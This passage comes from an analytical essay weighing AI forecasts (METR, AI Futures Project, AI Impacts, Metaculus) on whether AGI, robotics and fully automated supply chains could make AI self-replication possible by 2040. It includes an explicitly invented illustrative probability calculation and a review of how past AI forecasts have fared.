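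Their main evidence was METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI, and said it would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3- to 3-fold. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then extrapolated several measures, including the speedup that engineers report and the share of research that Anthropic has automated. Most of the simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. These extrapolations rely on overlapping evidence from inside AI companies, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from METR's published report, so outsiders can't check it.

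Other people who follow the field closely are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. In February, before METR's report, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simpler model with eight parameters to predict that AI would do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032.

None of these forecasts is about self-replication, but they can be compared with the dates by which self-replication would need AGI or, in the last row, full automation.

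| Forecast | Event | Expected date | Early enough for 2040? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces human AI researchers | 2027 | Yes |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | General AI that can assemble a model car | 2031 | Only on the faster timetable |
| Kwa of METR | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 | Only on the faster timetable |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task | 2042 | No |
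| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI for non-physical work | Late 2050s | No |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 | No |

The rows with early dates mainly cover research and other work done on computers. Even if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the robots and factories would still have to follow within 13 years.

### Why "AI 2040" is not a forecast for 2040

The AI Futures Project also published a long scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the scenario a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main proposals, which are to slow down research, make AI laboratories more open about their work, and spread power across more companies and countries. The scenario is not evidence that superintelligence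 will arrive in 2040, because that date comes from the proposed delay.

In the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Despite the delay and government limits on robot production, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months on average. Binder's automated economy would eventually grow about that fast, but it would start much more slowly.

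In *Superintelligence soon*, a July 2026 column, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) argued that even readers who accept the technological argument should doubt the economic one. He adapted a legal maxim about witnesses, "false in one thing, false in everything", to propose that an absurd key premise is reason enough to dismiss a whole scenario. This rule is too strict for the policy proposals, since a government could require more openness from AI companies whether or not the growth figures were right. It is more reasonable for the story, because the events of the later 2030s depend on the growth before them.

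### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities below are invented to show the method. The calculation has four steps, each with a deadline that falls between its dates in the slower and faster timetables. It also allows for two possible worlds, a fast one (40 percent chance) in which AI greatly speeds up research and engineering, and a slow one in which AI helps much less.

| Step | Fast world | Slow world | Average of both worlds | Chance if the earlier steps succeeded |
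|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2033 | 90% | 30% | 54% | 54% |
| Robots for nearly all physical jobs by 2035 | 70% | 30% | 46% | 57% |
| Supply chain without people, chips included, by 2038 | 50% | 10% | 26% | 43% |
| Complete working copy by the end of 2040 | 50% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| All four | 16% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 6.5% |

The correct total is 6.5 percent:

0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 0.3% ≈ 6.5%

Multiplying the averages gives only 2.5 percent, because this treats the steps as independent. If AGI arrives by 2033, we are probably in the fast world, where the robots are also more likely. The last column accounts for this, and its four probabilities multiply to 6.5 percent.

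Real forecasts show the same connection. Superforecasters in the pilot study gave an 8 percent chance that AI progress would triple in speed, but their estimate rose to 18 percent for scenarios in which AI was already better than human researchers at month-long projects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Leaving out a step raises the total. Without the supply chain, the remaining three steps give 14 percent. That would be a fair estimate for an industry that imports its chips, but it is more than twice the chance of full self-replication. Stopping after the robots gives 31 percent, and stopping after AGI gives 54 percent. The table also leaves out steps, such as whether governments would allow the project. Adding that step, with an 80 percent chance in both worlds that they would, would lower the total to 5.2 percent.

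A forecaster can also make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into many small steps. Multiplying twenty steps at 90 percent each gives a 12 percent chance of success, but if success at the early steps makes the later ones nearly certain, the true probability is much higher.

Changing one number in the last column while keeping the others fixed shows which input matters most. A 10 percent chance of AGI by 2033, roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts might give, lowers the total to 1.2 percent. A 95 percent chance, closer to the AI Futures Project's view, raises it to 11 percent, and even certainty would raise it only to 12 percent. Varying the supply-chain step from 5 to 90 percent moves the total from less than 1 percent to 14 percent. The two inputs matter about equally in this example, but the published forecasts concentrate on AGI.

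### The record of AI forecasts

Many people suspect that forecasters predict breakthroughs will arrive just in time for them to benefit. In 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named this tendency the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had collected predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers, and found that the dates tended to fall around the predictor's seventieth birthday.

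Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, and their data did not support it. Moravec doesn't fit the pattern either, since he was born in 1948 and will turn 92 in 2040. Armstrong and Sotala also found that more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait until AI can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, a drop of 27 years in eight. This matters because the surveys would mean little if human-level AI always seemed about twenty years away.

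The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, drew wide attention to that year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November Eli Lifland moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Shifts of this size within a year suggest that the latest date could also be several years wrong.

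Experts have recently underestimated AI several times. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies reached that standard in July 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours. METR reported one of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Lifland and colleagues admit that, less than three months before METR's November report, even their most aggressive forecast gave the speedup they now infer less than a 4 percent chance.

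*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems with a million-dollar reward, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30 percent. If the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge holds up, AI did much of the work of solving one of the seven about 14 years before 2040. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi. The shorter version should be easier for other mathematicians to study.

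Forecasters don't always err in that direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who entered its forecasting survey for 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Researchers in AI Impacts' later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks it has asked about since 2016.

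The recent underestimates were of progress in software and mathematics, where a program can often check the answer. Between 2016 and 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' surveys moved their forecast for when machines could replace AI researchers earlier, but moved their forecasts for physical jobs such as truck driver, shop assistant and surgeon later. The household robots Moravec predicted are also well over a decade late. The recent surprises are therefore a reason to expect AGI sooner than the surveys suggest, but a much weaker reason to expect robots and automated chip factories sooner.
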